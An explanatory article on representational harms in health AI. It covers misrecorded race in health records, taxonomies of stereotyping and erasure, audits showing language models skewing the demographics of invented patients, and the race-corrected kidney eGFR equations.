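# Representational harms from health AI: stereotyping, erasure and denial of self-identification in medical data

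## What representational harm is and how patients become categories in medical data

A representational harm is damage that a system does to a social group's standing, or to its members, by how it depicts or classifies them. Machine learning researchers took up the term in 2017, mostly with search engines and photo software in mind. In health care, the term covers language models that invent stereotyped patients, medical formulas that include a term for the patient's race, records that give people an identity they never stated, and lists of races and genders that omit some of the people who have to use them. Representational harm differs from a refused treatment or a wrong diagnosis, though it can lead to either.

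Many of these systems draw on the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file that a clinic or hospital keeps on a patient. According to *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records* (Perets, Stagno and colleagues, 2024), this file holds the patient's demographics, notes, diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. Developers also use these files as training data, the examples from which medical AI derives the patterns it applies to new patients. A mistake about a patient's identity can therefore affect AI systems used far from the clinic that recorded it.

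*Avoiding Racist and Judgmental Clinical Documentation* (Roth, Lazris and colleagues, 2024) gives American family doctors a teaching case about such a mistake. A 55-year-old man opens his record through the hospital's online portal and finds that his new primary care physician has described him as an "African-American male" with high blood pressure "due to noncompliance with medical care". The man identifies as Dominican Hispanic. He had just started a job, his insurance had not yet taken effect, and he could not afford his prescriptions or follow-up visits. He complains to the hospital. The case does not include the source of the label, but researchers, mostly in the United States, have documented where such a label can enter a record and where it can go next.

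### From the registration desk to the model

A clerk is usually the first person to choose a patient's racial and ethnic category. At the New York teaching hospital that Proumen et al. (2023) studied, registration clerks ask patients for their race and ethnicity and enter the answers in the EHR. This works only if the clerk remembers to ask and feels comfortable doing so. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, cite research in which clerks went by the patient's surname or appearance instead. Doctors do this too. A family physician interviewed for *Racial biases in healthcare* could not recall ever asking a patient about race, "because I can see with my eyes". A patient at the desk can correct the entry immediately if someone asks the question or shows them the screen.

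The clerk fills in each demographic field, the slot in the record for race, ethnicity, sex, gender or age, from a list that other people wrote and that neither the clerk nor the patient can add to. US hospitals mostly follow the categories of the federal Office of Management and Budget, which in 1997 set five races and, as a separate question, two ethnicities ("Hispanic or Latino" and "Not Hispanic or Latino"). A Dominican man could state that he was Hispanic but still had to choose from the five races. In March 2024 the office revised the list to seven categories, which include Hispanic or Latino and a new category, Middle Eastern or North African. Hospitals may add finer options as long as each fits within a federal category. Tsalidis and colleagues, who worked on a project pooling records from several hospitals, found sites with more than 100 subcategories of ethnicity.

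The physician's note is free text. Medical schools teach students to open a patient's history with age, race and sex, as Roth and colleagues point out, so a doctor may write one race in the note while the race field holds another. Patients in the United States can now read both the note and the field, but changing them takes persistence. One patient, writing on KevinMD (2021), found a diagnosis in her chart that was not hers. Her doctors tried to delete it and could not, so she had to send the hospital a signed request for an amendment. Proumen et al. offered corrections to patients whose demographic entries turned out to be wrong, but those patients were taking part in a study. Nearly 1 in 10 people who look at their online record ask for a correction of some kind, according to the US government page *How to Check It*. The page's checklist of personal details includes name, address, insurance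 plan and identification numbers, but not race, ethnicity or gender.

A patient's recorded race or ethnicity may change between visits. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that among Michigan patients who came for emergency care at least twice, 1.7% of adults and 7% of children had a different race or ethnicity recorded on different visits to the same hospital or health system. Anyone who builds a research dataset from such records must choose one value per person, without the patient's involvement.

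Shiekh, Williams and Axson (2025), in *Development of an algorithm for ethnicity recording*, tested rules for assigning a single ethnicity to each of 54 million patients in England. The rule behind the published dataset takes the ethnicity that appears most often in a person's records. It breaks ties by taking the most recent entry, then by preferring the general practice's entry to the hospital's, and finally by choosing the group that is larger in the national census. Changing most of these choices made little difference to the ethnicities assigned. But when the researchers stopped preferring a named group over "Other", the share of patients in "Other" rose from 0.80% to 2.38%, an increase of roughly 850,000 people.

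One American study, *Documentation of social determinants of health for patients with type 2 diabetes*, put Hispanic patients of any race into one group and everyone else into non-Hispanic groups. The Dominican patient's place in that study would have depended entirely on the ethnicity field. If his record said "Not Hispanic" and "Black", he would have been counted as non-Hispanic Black, and nothing in the data would have revealed the error. Labels can also be lost when data is transferred. *Assessing disparities through missing race and ethnicity data* examines six centres that sent data to a juvenile arthritis registry. The one that sent its data electronically had the most missing entries for race and ethnicity, because nobody had matched the hospital's fields to the registry's. Five of the six centres made no further attempt to fill such gaps. Patients cannot look up their own rows in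 research files, which commonly come without names. If a hospital corrects a patient's chart, the correction reaches the researchers only when they draw a fresh copy.

At the last step, the model's developer decides how to handle race. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* lists the usual options, including discarding race as a variable, adding other variables that might explain the differences between groups, and giving more weight to groups with few patients. Discarding the variable doesn't remove all information about race from the data. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) showed in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, and if a model reads notes, the text will still contain terms like "African-American". A clinician can overrule a bad output for one patient, but only the developer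 can change what the model does for everyone else.

### Depiction, allocation and accuracy

A wrong or crude label can do several kinds of harm, and one patient's kidney score shows how they differ. In the United States, patients with failing kidneys can join the transplant waiting list once their estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys clean the blood, drops below 20. At 18, Jordan Crowley had a single failing kidney, one Black grandparent and three white grandparents. Newser's *The Teen Would Be on the Transplant List —If He Were White* reports that his doctors put his eGFR at 21. A Slate article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society reports that he would have scored 17 as a white patient. The difference came from a race correction, a term in the equation that changed the result according to the patient's recorded race.

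Crowley's absence from the list is an allocative harm, which occurs when a system unfairly withholds a resource or opportunity. The Markup (2025) reports that the calculation made it harder for Black patients in general to get onto the list.

Whether 17 or 21 was closer to true kidney function is a question about accuracy. When an equation or model makes larger errors for one group than for another, researchers call this a quality-of-service harm. Detecting it here would require comparing the estimates with direct measurements of kidney function in many patients from each group, because the two scores alone can't reveal it.

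The equation caused representational harm by sorting patients by race. To use it, someone had to decide whether a young man with three white grandparents had a Black body or a white one, on the premise that the two filter blood differently. That classification would have been just as crude if donor kidneys had been plentiful, or if the estimates had been equally accurate for everyone. WHYY's *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney* reports that the US transplant network has since ordered hospitals to use only race-neutral results when they add patients to the list. The order removes the sorting and changes who gets a place. Researchers still have to measure how well the new equations estimate kidney function in each group.

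The distinction between allocative and representational harm goes back to a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem With Bias*, by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. Until then, research on fairness in machine learning had dealt mostly with allocation, such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that this focus was too narrow, because much software produces words and pictures rather than allocating anything. These can change what people believe about a group, and so the group's position in society.

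Crawford brought the idea to a large technical audience the same year in "The Trouble with Bias", a keynote lecture at the main conference on neural networks. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* quotes her as saying that representational harms "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", and that they can do so "regardless of whether resources are being withheld". Packt Hub's notes on the lecture add that representations affect attitudes slowly and are hard to track, unlike allocations, which happen at a definite moment and are easy to count.

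Crawford also described how one harm can turn into the other. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had found in 2013 that searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who sees such an advertisement when looking up an applicant may hire someone else. The Dominican patient's chart could cause similar harm, since the next doctor to open it will read "noncompliance" before meeting him. Roth and colleagues cite research in which stigmatising language in records affected other clinicians' attitudes and prescribing.

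At least in medicine, allocational bias can arise without a stereotype of the patients it harms. Perets and colleagues recount a well-known case in which a program used patients' past health spending to predict their future needs. Black patients had used the health system less, so the program gave priority to affluent white patients. The fault lay in using spending as a stand-in for need. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review that still uses the three-way division, therefore makes too strong a claim for medicine when it calls allocational bias "a direct consequence of representational bias".

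### Types of representational harm

Katzman and colleagues studied image tagging, in which software attaches words to photographs, and identified four ways it can harm a group's standing.

- **Reifying** means treating a category that people made as if it were natural, fixed and objective. Their example is software that sorts faces into two genders, as though there were only two and anyone could see which was which.
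- **Stereotyping** means applying an over-generalised belief about a group to its members. Some systems tag women doctors as nurses.
- **Demeaning** means suggesting that members of a group deserve less respect. The tag "gorilla" on a picture of Black people did this grossly, and "costume" on a religious group's wedding clothes does it more quietly.
- **Erasing** means failing to recognise a group or what is distinctive about it, as when a system has tags for Christian objects and none for a menorah. Correct tags can erase too. "People", "walking" and "street" are all true of a photograph of suffragists on the march, and they leave out what the women were marching about.

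These types apply fairly easily to medicine. An equation with a race correction reifies race. The note about the Dominican patient stereotypes him if the physician was readier to write "noncompliance" because the patient's race was recorded beside it, and the patient evidently found the note demeaning. A menu that omits a patient's group erases that group.

Denial of self-identification means assigning an identity to a person without asking, or giving them no way to state or correct it. Katzman and colleagues distinguish it from their four types of representational harm. They define representational harm as harm to a group's standing, which affects all its members, including people who have had no contact with the software. Denial of self-identification affects one person, who loses some control over how others see and treat them. A clerk's wrong guess about one Dominican man's identity,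 for example, doesn't change the position of Dominicans in American society.

They argue that a pattern of such guesses can cause all four kinds of harm. When staff or software regularly decide race by looking, they reinforce the belief that race is visible, along with stereotypes about the features they rely on. Putting someone in the wrong group can be demeaning, as misgendering is, and if the menu lacks the right group, everyone in that group disappears from the data. Allocative harm can follow, because a label makes people easier to single out for surveillance or dismissal. Proumen et al. found something like this pattern among only 117 patients in New York. The recorded race was right for most white and Black patients and wrong for every patient who identified as multiracial.

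Researchers have not agreed on how to classify denial of self-identification. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, listed it among five types of representational harm that they credited to Katzman and colleagues. The published version of Katzman and colleagues' taxonomy (2023) placed it elsewhere. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and classed it as a representational harm. They also listed alienation, which occurs when a system ignores how a person's membership in a group bears on what is depicted, especially where the group has suffered injustice. The case for treating alienation as a separate type is thin, because Shelby and colleagues found it only in Katzman and colleagues' work, and the published version of that taxonomy treats the suffragists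 example as erasure.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, object that writers on the subject use "harm" sometimes for what a system does and sometimes for what happens as a result. They use "stereotyping", "demeaning" and "erasure" only for the behaviour, and define the harm as its effect, the entrenchment of an unjust social hierarchy. They argue that this effect occurs as soon as the system produces the output, although whether a depiction alone does harm remains in dispute. They also count flattering and neutral generalisations as stereotypes, which matters for medicine because a sentence linking a group to a disease may have no hostile tone.

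A list of types of representational harm is useful because people asked to imagine what might go wrong tend to think of other harms. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a user study on consumer health applications that considered 17 kinds of harm. Among participants who had not first read stories about such applications, 79.1% of answers concerned privacy or well-being. Answers from those who had read the stories were spread much more evenly across the kinds of harm.

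### How a language model links groups with diseases

A language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next. For each word (or piece of a word) in its vocabulary it computes a probability given everything written so far:

$$P(\text{next word} \mid \text{preceding words})$$

The program writes text by drawing a word according to these probabilities, adding it to the end, and repeating. Developers train the model by running it over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. The model ends up with something like a table of which groups get which diseases, though nobody enters one, because people write about groups and diseases together. If "hypertension" often follows "African-American male" in the training text, its probability after those words goes up.

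How often two things appear together in text is a poor guide to how often they occur together in life. Suppose a disease is equally common in groups A and B, and doctors have written 100 notes about patients with the disease from each group. They mention the patient's group in 80 of the notes on A and 20 of the notes on B, so four in five of the notes that mention a group are about A. A model that has fitted this text well will name A about four times as often as B when asked for a typical patient with the disease. Some associations in medical text reflect real differences in who falls ill and others come from writers' habits, but predicting the next word doesn't separate the two.

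The same process attaches descriptions of behaviour to groups. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined a model trained on hospital notes. The model was less likely than expected to predict "agitated" for Black patients and more likely to predict it for Hispanic patients and Asian men. "Confused" was less likely for Hispanic patients of both genders, which the audit classes as erasure because clinicians need to know when a patient is confused. Words for active behaviour, whether cooperating or resisting, were consistently less likely for Black patients. The audit classes the uneven use of "agitated" as demeaning, which is debatable because the result for Black patients runs against the expected stereotype. Katzman and colleagues had warned of this problem in image tagging, where the same measurement could be evidence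 for any of the four harms and researchers had to argue for the one they meant.

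## How generative models stereotype patients

The links between groups and diseases in a language model's probabilities come out when someone asks the model to invent a patient. Researchers test for this one disease at a time. They ask for a clinical vignette, a short written patient case of the kind medical schools use for teaching, and repeat the request hundreds of times. Then they count the races and genders of the invented patients and subtract each group's share of real patients with the disease. The result is the group's misrepresentation, in percentage points:

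$$\text{misrepresentation} = \text{share of generated cases} - \text{share of real cases}$$

Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, illustrate misrepresentation with HIV. If 60% of the HIV patients a model invents are Black, and 40% of real American HIV patients are, the misrepresentation of Black patients is +20 percentage points.

For any one disease, the scores of all the groups add up to zero, because a model can only over-represent one group by under-representing others. A small negative score can mean that the model never writes about a group at all. If 5% of real patients are Asian, for example, a model that never writes about an Asian patient gets a score of −5 for that group, which is the lowest possible.

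The score is accurate only if the figures for real patients are accurate. Agrawal (2024), in *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology*, asked three chatbots for invented cancer cases and compared them with a baseline in which Native Americans made up 21.2% of US cancer patients. That baseline is almost certainly wrong, because Native Americans are a few per cent of the US population at most. A chatbot that never writes about a Native American patient scores −21 against this baseline, but would score −1 if the real share were 1%.

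### GPT-4 and two reasoning models

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) introduced the test in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*. They chose 18 diagnoses. Some, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, are about equally common in all groups. Others have known biological associations, like sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, or real or supposed links to poverty and geography, like tuberculosis. The researchers wrote ten versions of the request, all asking for the patient's demographics, and sent each to OpenAI's GPT-4 100 times, which produced 1,000 patients per disease.

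GPT-4 exaggerated real demographic differences in disease. Women and people of African ancestry have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but GPT-4 made the patient Black in 966 of 1,000 cases and a Black woman in 810. Where it stated a gender, 97% of its rheumatoid arthritis patients and 96% of its multiple sclerosis patients were women. It wrote about men substantially more often than women for COVID-19 and colon cancer. It stereotyped Hispanic and Asian patients by overrepresenting them in hepatitis B and tuberculosis cases, and generally included so few of them in cases of other diseases that it came close to erasing them.

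Docking and colleagues repeated the test on two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each model produced 1,000 vignettes for each of the same 18 conditions, making 36,000 in total. Hardly any were near-copies of one another. The table gives the median misrepresentation across the 18 conditions, in percentage points, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

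| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

GPT-4's median for Black patients had been 15 points. Docking and colleagues counted an error of more than 20 points as significant. By that standard, o3-mini got at least one race wrong in 14 of the 18 conditions and DeepSeek-R1 in 16, compared with 12 for GPT-4. The newer models did about as badly as GPT-4 on gender, with o3-mini wrong in 10 conditions and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 each wrong in 12. Both newer models consistently over-represented whichever gender has more real patients.

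DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini have almost identical medians for Asian patients, but their ranges differ. DeepSeek-R1 over-represented Asian patients by up to 47 percentage points. o3-mini never over-represented them, and in one condition it fell 37 points short. Asian patients must therefore make up at least 37% of real cases of that condition, so o3-mini was under-representing one of the main groups who have it. The 20-point threshold also detects erasure poorly, because a model can leave out a group entirely without crossing the threshold if that group makes up less than 20% of real patients.

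Docking and colleagues think the higher scores may mean that reasoning makes stereotyping worse. They read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for 20 randomly chosen vignettes and found that the model chose the patient's demographics based on statements that the disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without giving any figures. They suggest that spelling out such associations strengthens them. But 20 is a small sample, and the study included no non-reasoning counterpart of either model, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between these models and GPT-4.

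The comparison is also limited because Docking and colleagues reused the published GPT-4 figures instead of rerunning the model. They specified American patients, while the original requests named no country. That difference probably matters little, because Zack and colleagues got similar results from GPT-4 with and without a mention of the United States. Both studies used the same few racial categories, listing "Hispanic" as a race and leaving out Native American and multiracial patients.

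Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, ran a smaller version of the test on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. They collected 100 cases of each of ten conditions from every model, and told the models to follow the real epidemiological distributions and avoid stereotypes. All five models still departed from the real racial shares in all ten conditions. The paper measures the departure with a chi-square statistic, which for each group squares the gap between the generated and expected number of cases, divides by the expected number, and adds up the results. A model that drew all 100 patients from a group with 40% of the real cases would score 150. GPT-4.1 departed least, with an average of 152, and Gemini 2.5 Pro departed most, with 211. These averages don't convert into percentage points, so they can't be compared with the medians for o3-mini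 and DeepSeek-R1.

### Typical patients and random samples

Much of this has a fairly innocent explanation, which Docking and colleagues raise. Someone who asks for one patient with a disease may want a typical patient, and a model that supplies one every time will fail a test that requires a random sample. Suppose four groups account for the following shares of a disease's cases, and the model always picks the largest group.

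| Group | Real cases | Generated cases | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | +60 |
| B | 30% | 0% | −30 |
| C | 20% | 0% | −20 |
| D | 10% | 0% | −10 |

The model can get these scores without having learned anything false about the disease. Always saying A is even the best way to guess the next real patient's group. It is right 40% of the time, while guessing at random in the correct proportions is right only 30% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.3).

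The results for gender fit this explanation well, since a model that always picks the more common gender would exaggerate the majority in the way Docking and colleagues observed. But there are exceptions. For example, in Agrawal's test Bing Chat made 18 of 100 breast cancer patients men, although men make up under 1% of real patients.

Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, used 50 vignettes in which the patient's sex should have made no difference to the initial diagnosis. They left the sex out and told four models to answer with one word, "male" or "female". All four answered "female" every time for psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology, and "male" every time for cardiology and urology. Real prevalence could explain such uniform answers, because if two patients in three are women, "female" is the better guess every time.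 Tsintsiper and colleagues conclude that it cannot, because depression and anxiety are only 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men. The specialty results also rest on very few cases, as the 50 vignettes covered 44 specialties.

In the same study, GPT-4o-mini always abstained from assigning a sex when it was allowed to. At the middle of three randomness settings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet abstained in 84% of cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 80% and DeepSeek's model in 58%. A model that never states a patient's sex unprompted may still strongly favor one sex when the prompt requires an answer, as it does in the vignette tests.

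One of the study's results counts against the explanation that the models were picking the more common sex for each condition. When given the same vignettes and not allowed to abstain, GPT-4o-mini answered "female" 70% of the time and Gemini 36%. If both had been picking the more common sex, they would have agreed.

The explanation has a more serious problem with race, because the group with the highest rate of a disease often doesn't have the most patients. If a disease affects 10% of a town's 600 majority residents and 20% of its 150 minority residents, the minority has twice the rate but only 30 patients, compared with 60 in the majority. The typical patient therefore belongs to the majority. A model that infers that a patient is from the minority because the disease is more prevalent there has made a mistake about probability, and DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning seems to make this mistake.

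GPT-4, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 all over-represented Black patients when writing about hypertension. White Americans outnumber Black Americans by more than four to one, so a disease has to be more than four times as common among Black people before they form the larger group of patients. The difference in hypertension rates is far smaller than that. A model that always chose the typical patient would therefore write about white patients and under-represent Black ones.

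GPT-4's answers for other countries support the same conclusion. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user taught medicine in Canada or Norway, it produced many more white patients for most diseases. Sarcoidosis was an exception. The share of sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 described as Black was still larger than the actual share in the United States, even though Norway has proportionally far fewer Black residents and a typical Norwegian patient with any disease is not Black.

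Could the software's randomness setting be turning a mild preference into an extreme one? The setting, known as temperature, sharpens or flattens the model's word probabilities before each draw. At temperature $T$ the probability $p_i$ of option $i$ becomes

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Zack and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7. If the model chose the patient's race in a single draw, and its probabilities matched real shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the generated shares would be about 46%, 31%, 17% and 6%. This distortion is small compared with GPT-4's 97% for sarcoidosis. They also tried settings between 0 and 1 and saw no substantial change, so the skew must already be present in the model's probabilities.

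The defence also depends on one person asking only once. A lecturer who needs a single case of sarcoidosis loses little if the patient is a Black woman. But the model handles each request separately, so it can't balance one answer against another. If every lecturer in a country asks for the same case, their students will see hardly any white men with the disease. Zack and colleagues doubt that clinicians would notice a skew by looking at one case at a time. They also worry about developers who use generated cases to train other models, for which a hundred copies of the typical patient are the wrong data. Xing and Gouliev asked for the right distribution and it didn't help, though a model that handles requests separately could have followed that instruction only by choosing patients at random.

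The objection therefore justifies much of the exaggeration, especially for gender, when a user wants one illustrative case. It doesn't justify choosing a group that isn't the typical one, and it doesn't apply when a user needs a realistic set of patients.

### Whether the training text explains the skew

Counting words in a model's training text is not a reliable way to find its stereotypes, because models do not simply repeat the patterns in that text. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* compared the model's predictions with the hospital notes used to train it. The word "requested" appears 8.5 times per 10,000 words in the notes on Black patients and 4.5 times in those on white patients, yet the model made it, along with other words for active behaviour, less likely for Black patients. Of the 32 statistically significant differences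 between groups, 21 ran in the opposite direction to the notes. The audit concludes that most of the bias comes from the model amplifying patterns, with less of it inherited from the data.

That conclusion is doubtful, because amplifying a pattern means exaggerating it, and these results reverse it. ClinicalBERT's developers built it from BERT, which Google had trained on books and Wikipedia, so some associations may come from text that the audit didn't count. The word counts cover the notes as a whole, but the model was completing sentences into which the researcher had inserted a race and a gender. The researcher acknowledges that such phrasing may be rare in the notes. The audit's tables also list only 17 of the 32 differences, so readers can't check the total. Still, the audit gives developers a reason not to rely on word counts alone, because a simple count can suggest the opposite of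 what the model does.

### Simulated patients

Some medical schools use language models to play patients whom students can question. The teacher specifies who the patient is, and the model fills in symptoms and habits. *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) describes an audit of this use. Researchers varied six demographic characteristics in 216 combinations and ran 4,320 conversations about whether the patient needed PrEP, medication that prevents HIV infection. Anal sex featured in the cases of all the gay men, 83% of the bisexual men and 3% of the heterosexual men.

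Yesil gives no real-world rates for comparison, so the extent of the misrepresentation is unknown, but no real group of gay men is so uniform. Students are supposed to learn about a patient's sexual behavior by asking. With these patients, they could infer it from sexual orientation instead, and they would get little practice in recognizing heterosexual men who need PrEP. The audit covers only this scenario.

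It also separates two points at which stereotypes can enter. The model first writes a case that fixes the patient's background, then improvises answers in that role. The model gave women higher alcohol use in the written cases but portrayed them as drinking less in the role-play. These tendencies cancelled out in the finished conversations, so a teacher who checked only those would have missed both. Demographics predicted five of nine improvised answers in the full simulation and two of nine when the model played control cases.

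Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, compared simulated people with a national survey. Four models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.7, received descriptions of people from 120 demographic groups and filled in a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. Their instructions were to give the answers that were statistically likely for each group. Individual responses looked sound, and only 2.7% of those with high scores broke the rule that a diagnosis of depression requires low mood or loss of interest. At the population level, however, scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group with a survey benchmark.

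The simulations also misrepresented the differences between groups, exaggerating the gap by income and, on average, erasing the gap by race. People on low incomes score 2.0 points more than people on high incomes in the survey, but scored 4.75 points more in the simulations. Part of the excess comes from the descriptions, which said that the low-income people were on Medicaid, the public insurance for poorer Americans. Limiting Keough's low-income benchmark to people on Medicaid raises the survey gap to 3.3 points, still well below the simulated one. Black Americans score 0.3 points higher than white Americans in the survey, but this gap disappeared when averaged across the four models. Two models shrank it and two flattened or reversed it.

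The models can't be defended as describing the typical patient, because the average adult in every one of these groups has few symptoms. A better defence is that the models portrayed the people as patients, who would be more depressed than the general public. Keough found that the models' scores were lower than those of one comparison group, people entering treatment who had been chosen for severe depression. Portraying people as patients might explain why all the scores were high, but not why the gap between rich and poor grew while the gap between Black and white people vanished.

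A patient's demographic group also affects which diseases models suggest when they advise on real symptoms. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) found that Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini tended to give young women a diagnosis linked to women of childbearing age, and sent them to emergency care less often than young men with identical symptoms.

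### Generated pictures and patients without a stated disease

Teachers use image generators to illustrate lessons, but the images show a skewed mix of people. *Towards representative GenAI in health professions education* compared census and survey figures with clinical images from DALL·E 3 and Midjourney and with groups of simulated patients from two OpenAI GPT models. The models over-represented light-skinned people, men and middle-aged adults, and almost completely omitted some ethnic and age groups.

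This seems to conflict with the vignette tests, in which Black patients were far too common, probably because the requests were different. Zack and colleagues named a disease in every request, and many of those diseases are strongly associated with one group. For *Demographic biases in AI generated simulated patient cohorts*, researchers asked each of two GPT models for 250 patients in the United Kingdom and gave no demographic guidance. Both sets of results would make sense if a model's default patient is a light-skinned, middle-aged man and other people appear mainly when the request names a disease associated with their group. Giving both kinds of request to the same model would test this directly.

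Counting patients by group is harder in these studies than in the vignette tests, where the model states the patient's race. The British researchers inferred sex and ethnicity from the invented patients' names, using a classifier built on census data. Many Black Britons of Caribbean descent have surnames that are common among white Britons, so a method like this can undercount Black patients. Pictures have no names attached, so whoever counts the people in them has to classify them by appearance, much as the registration clerks did.

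## Treating race as a biological property

High blood pressure is more common among Black Americans than among white Americans. A doctor who concludes from this that a particular Black woman must have high blood pressure is stereotyping her. Explaining the difference by saying that Black people's bodies are built differently is essentialism, the belief that a social category such as race reflects a fixed inner nature, usually a biological one. The rates alone aren't evidence for this explanation over others, because income, diet, stress and access to treatment also differ between the groups, and any of them could contribute to the difference.

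People can treat race as a biological property without believing that it is one. A nurse who has to choose "Black" or "not Black" before a calculator will run may see race as purely a social convention, but the patient's result still changes with the choice, as if Black patients' bodies were a different kind from everyone else's.

A language model's output can also stereotype patients without being essentialist. When DeepSeek-R1 chose a patient's race because a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, it stereotyped the patient but did not explain why the disease was more prevalent.

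Official guidance in the United States rejects essentialism about race. Tsalidis and colleagues quote the 2024 federal standard, which describes its racial categories as "sociopolitical constructs" and disclaims any attempt to define race biologically or genetically. They also quote the National Academies' advice that genetics researchers avoid "typological thinking", such as assuming that all members of a group are alike or that groups have sharp boundaries. A widely used kidney test relied on both assumptions for decades.

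### The kidney equations

Kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood. When they fail, creatinine builds up. Measuring the filtration rate directly means giving the patient a substance and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, which is too laborious for routine use, so laboratories estimate the rate from creatinine in a blood sample. When race-free equations came out in 2021, the most common equation in the United States was one that a research group called CKD-EPI had published in 2009. NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, a page from the US government's kidney institute, gives it as

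$$\text{eGFR} = 141 \times \min\!\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{\alpha} \times \max\!\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \times 1.018\ [\text{if female}] \times 1.159\ [\text{if African American}]$$

Here $S$ is creatinine in milligrams per deciliter. For men, $\kappa$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is −0.411, and women have their own values.

Take a man of 55 with a creatinine of 3.6, four times $\kappa$. The "min" term equals 1 and drops out. Without the race correction his result is

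$$141 \times 4^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{55} \approx 141 \times 0.187 \times 0.680 \approx 17.9$$

If the clinic has recorded him as Black, the laboratory multiplies this by 1.159 and reports 20.8. (With the age term at four decimal places, 0.9929, the two results are 17.8 and 20.7.) The 2021 equation has no race term, and its developers refitted the other constants. According to the National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)*, the constants are now 142, −1.200 and 0.9938, which gives

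$$142 \times 4^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{55} \approx 142 \times 0.189 \times 0.710 \approx 19.1$$

These differences matter because a patient who is not yet on dialysis begins to earn waiting time for a kidney transplant only when the result falls to 20. The man qualifies under the 2021 equation whatever his race. Under the 2009 equation, he would have qualified as a white patient, but as a Black patient he would have had to wait until his kidneys got worse. With that equation, a white man of 55 reached the threshold at a creatinine of 3.29 and a Black man of the same age at 3.72, which is 13% higher.

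The multiplier came from a regression, a statistical fit to data from 8,254 people whose filtration rates researchers had measured directly. Nearly a third of them were Black. At the same measured rate, the Black participants had higher creatinine on average, and the factor of 1.159 adjusted for that difference. This result describes only averages in the sample. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* traces the older biological explanation to studies from the 1990s, which attributed the difference to greater average muscle mass in Black people. The article calls this idea a misconception and a stereotype.

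Anyone who used the equation treated race as a biological property, even if they never accepted the muscle explanation. The equation raised the result by the same 15.9% for every patient the clinic had recorded as Black, including frail patients with very little muscle, but did not raise it for a white bodybuilder.

The size of the correction also depended on whom the researchers had studied. An older equation on the NIDDK page, from the MDRD Study, multiplies by 1.212 instead of 1.159. Jordan Crowley's two scores, 17 and 21, fit the older figure. Multiplying 17 by 1.159 gives just under 20, and he would have qualified. Researchers who tested the equations on African Europeans argued for a smaller factor than the one for African Americans, but a fixed property of Black bodies should not vary between continents. The equations also put everyone without the multiplier into a single group, though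 "not Black" evidently doesn't describe one kind of body. *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* cites preliminary data in which the 2009 equation significantly overestimated kidney function in Indians, even though they got no race correction.

### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network's (OPTN) order to use race-neutral estimates took effect in July 2022 and helped only future candidates. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* sets out a second rule. Since January 2023, the rule has required hospitals to check their lists for Black candidates who once scored above 20 but would have scored 20 or less without the race correction, and to restore the waiting time they lost.

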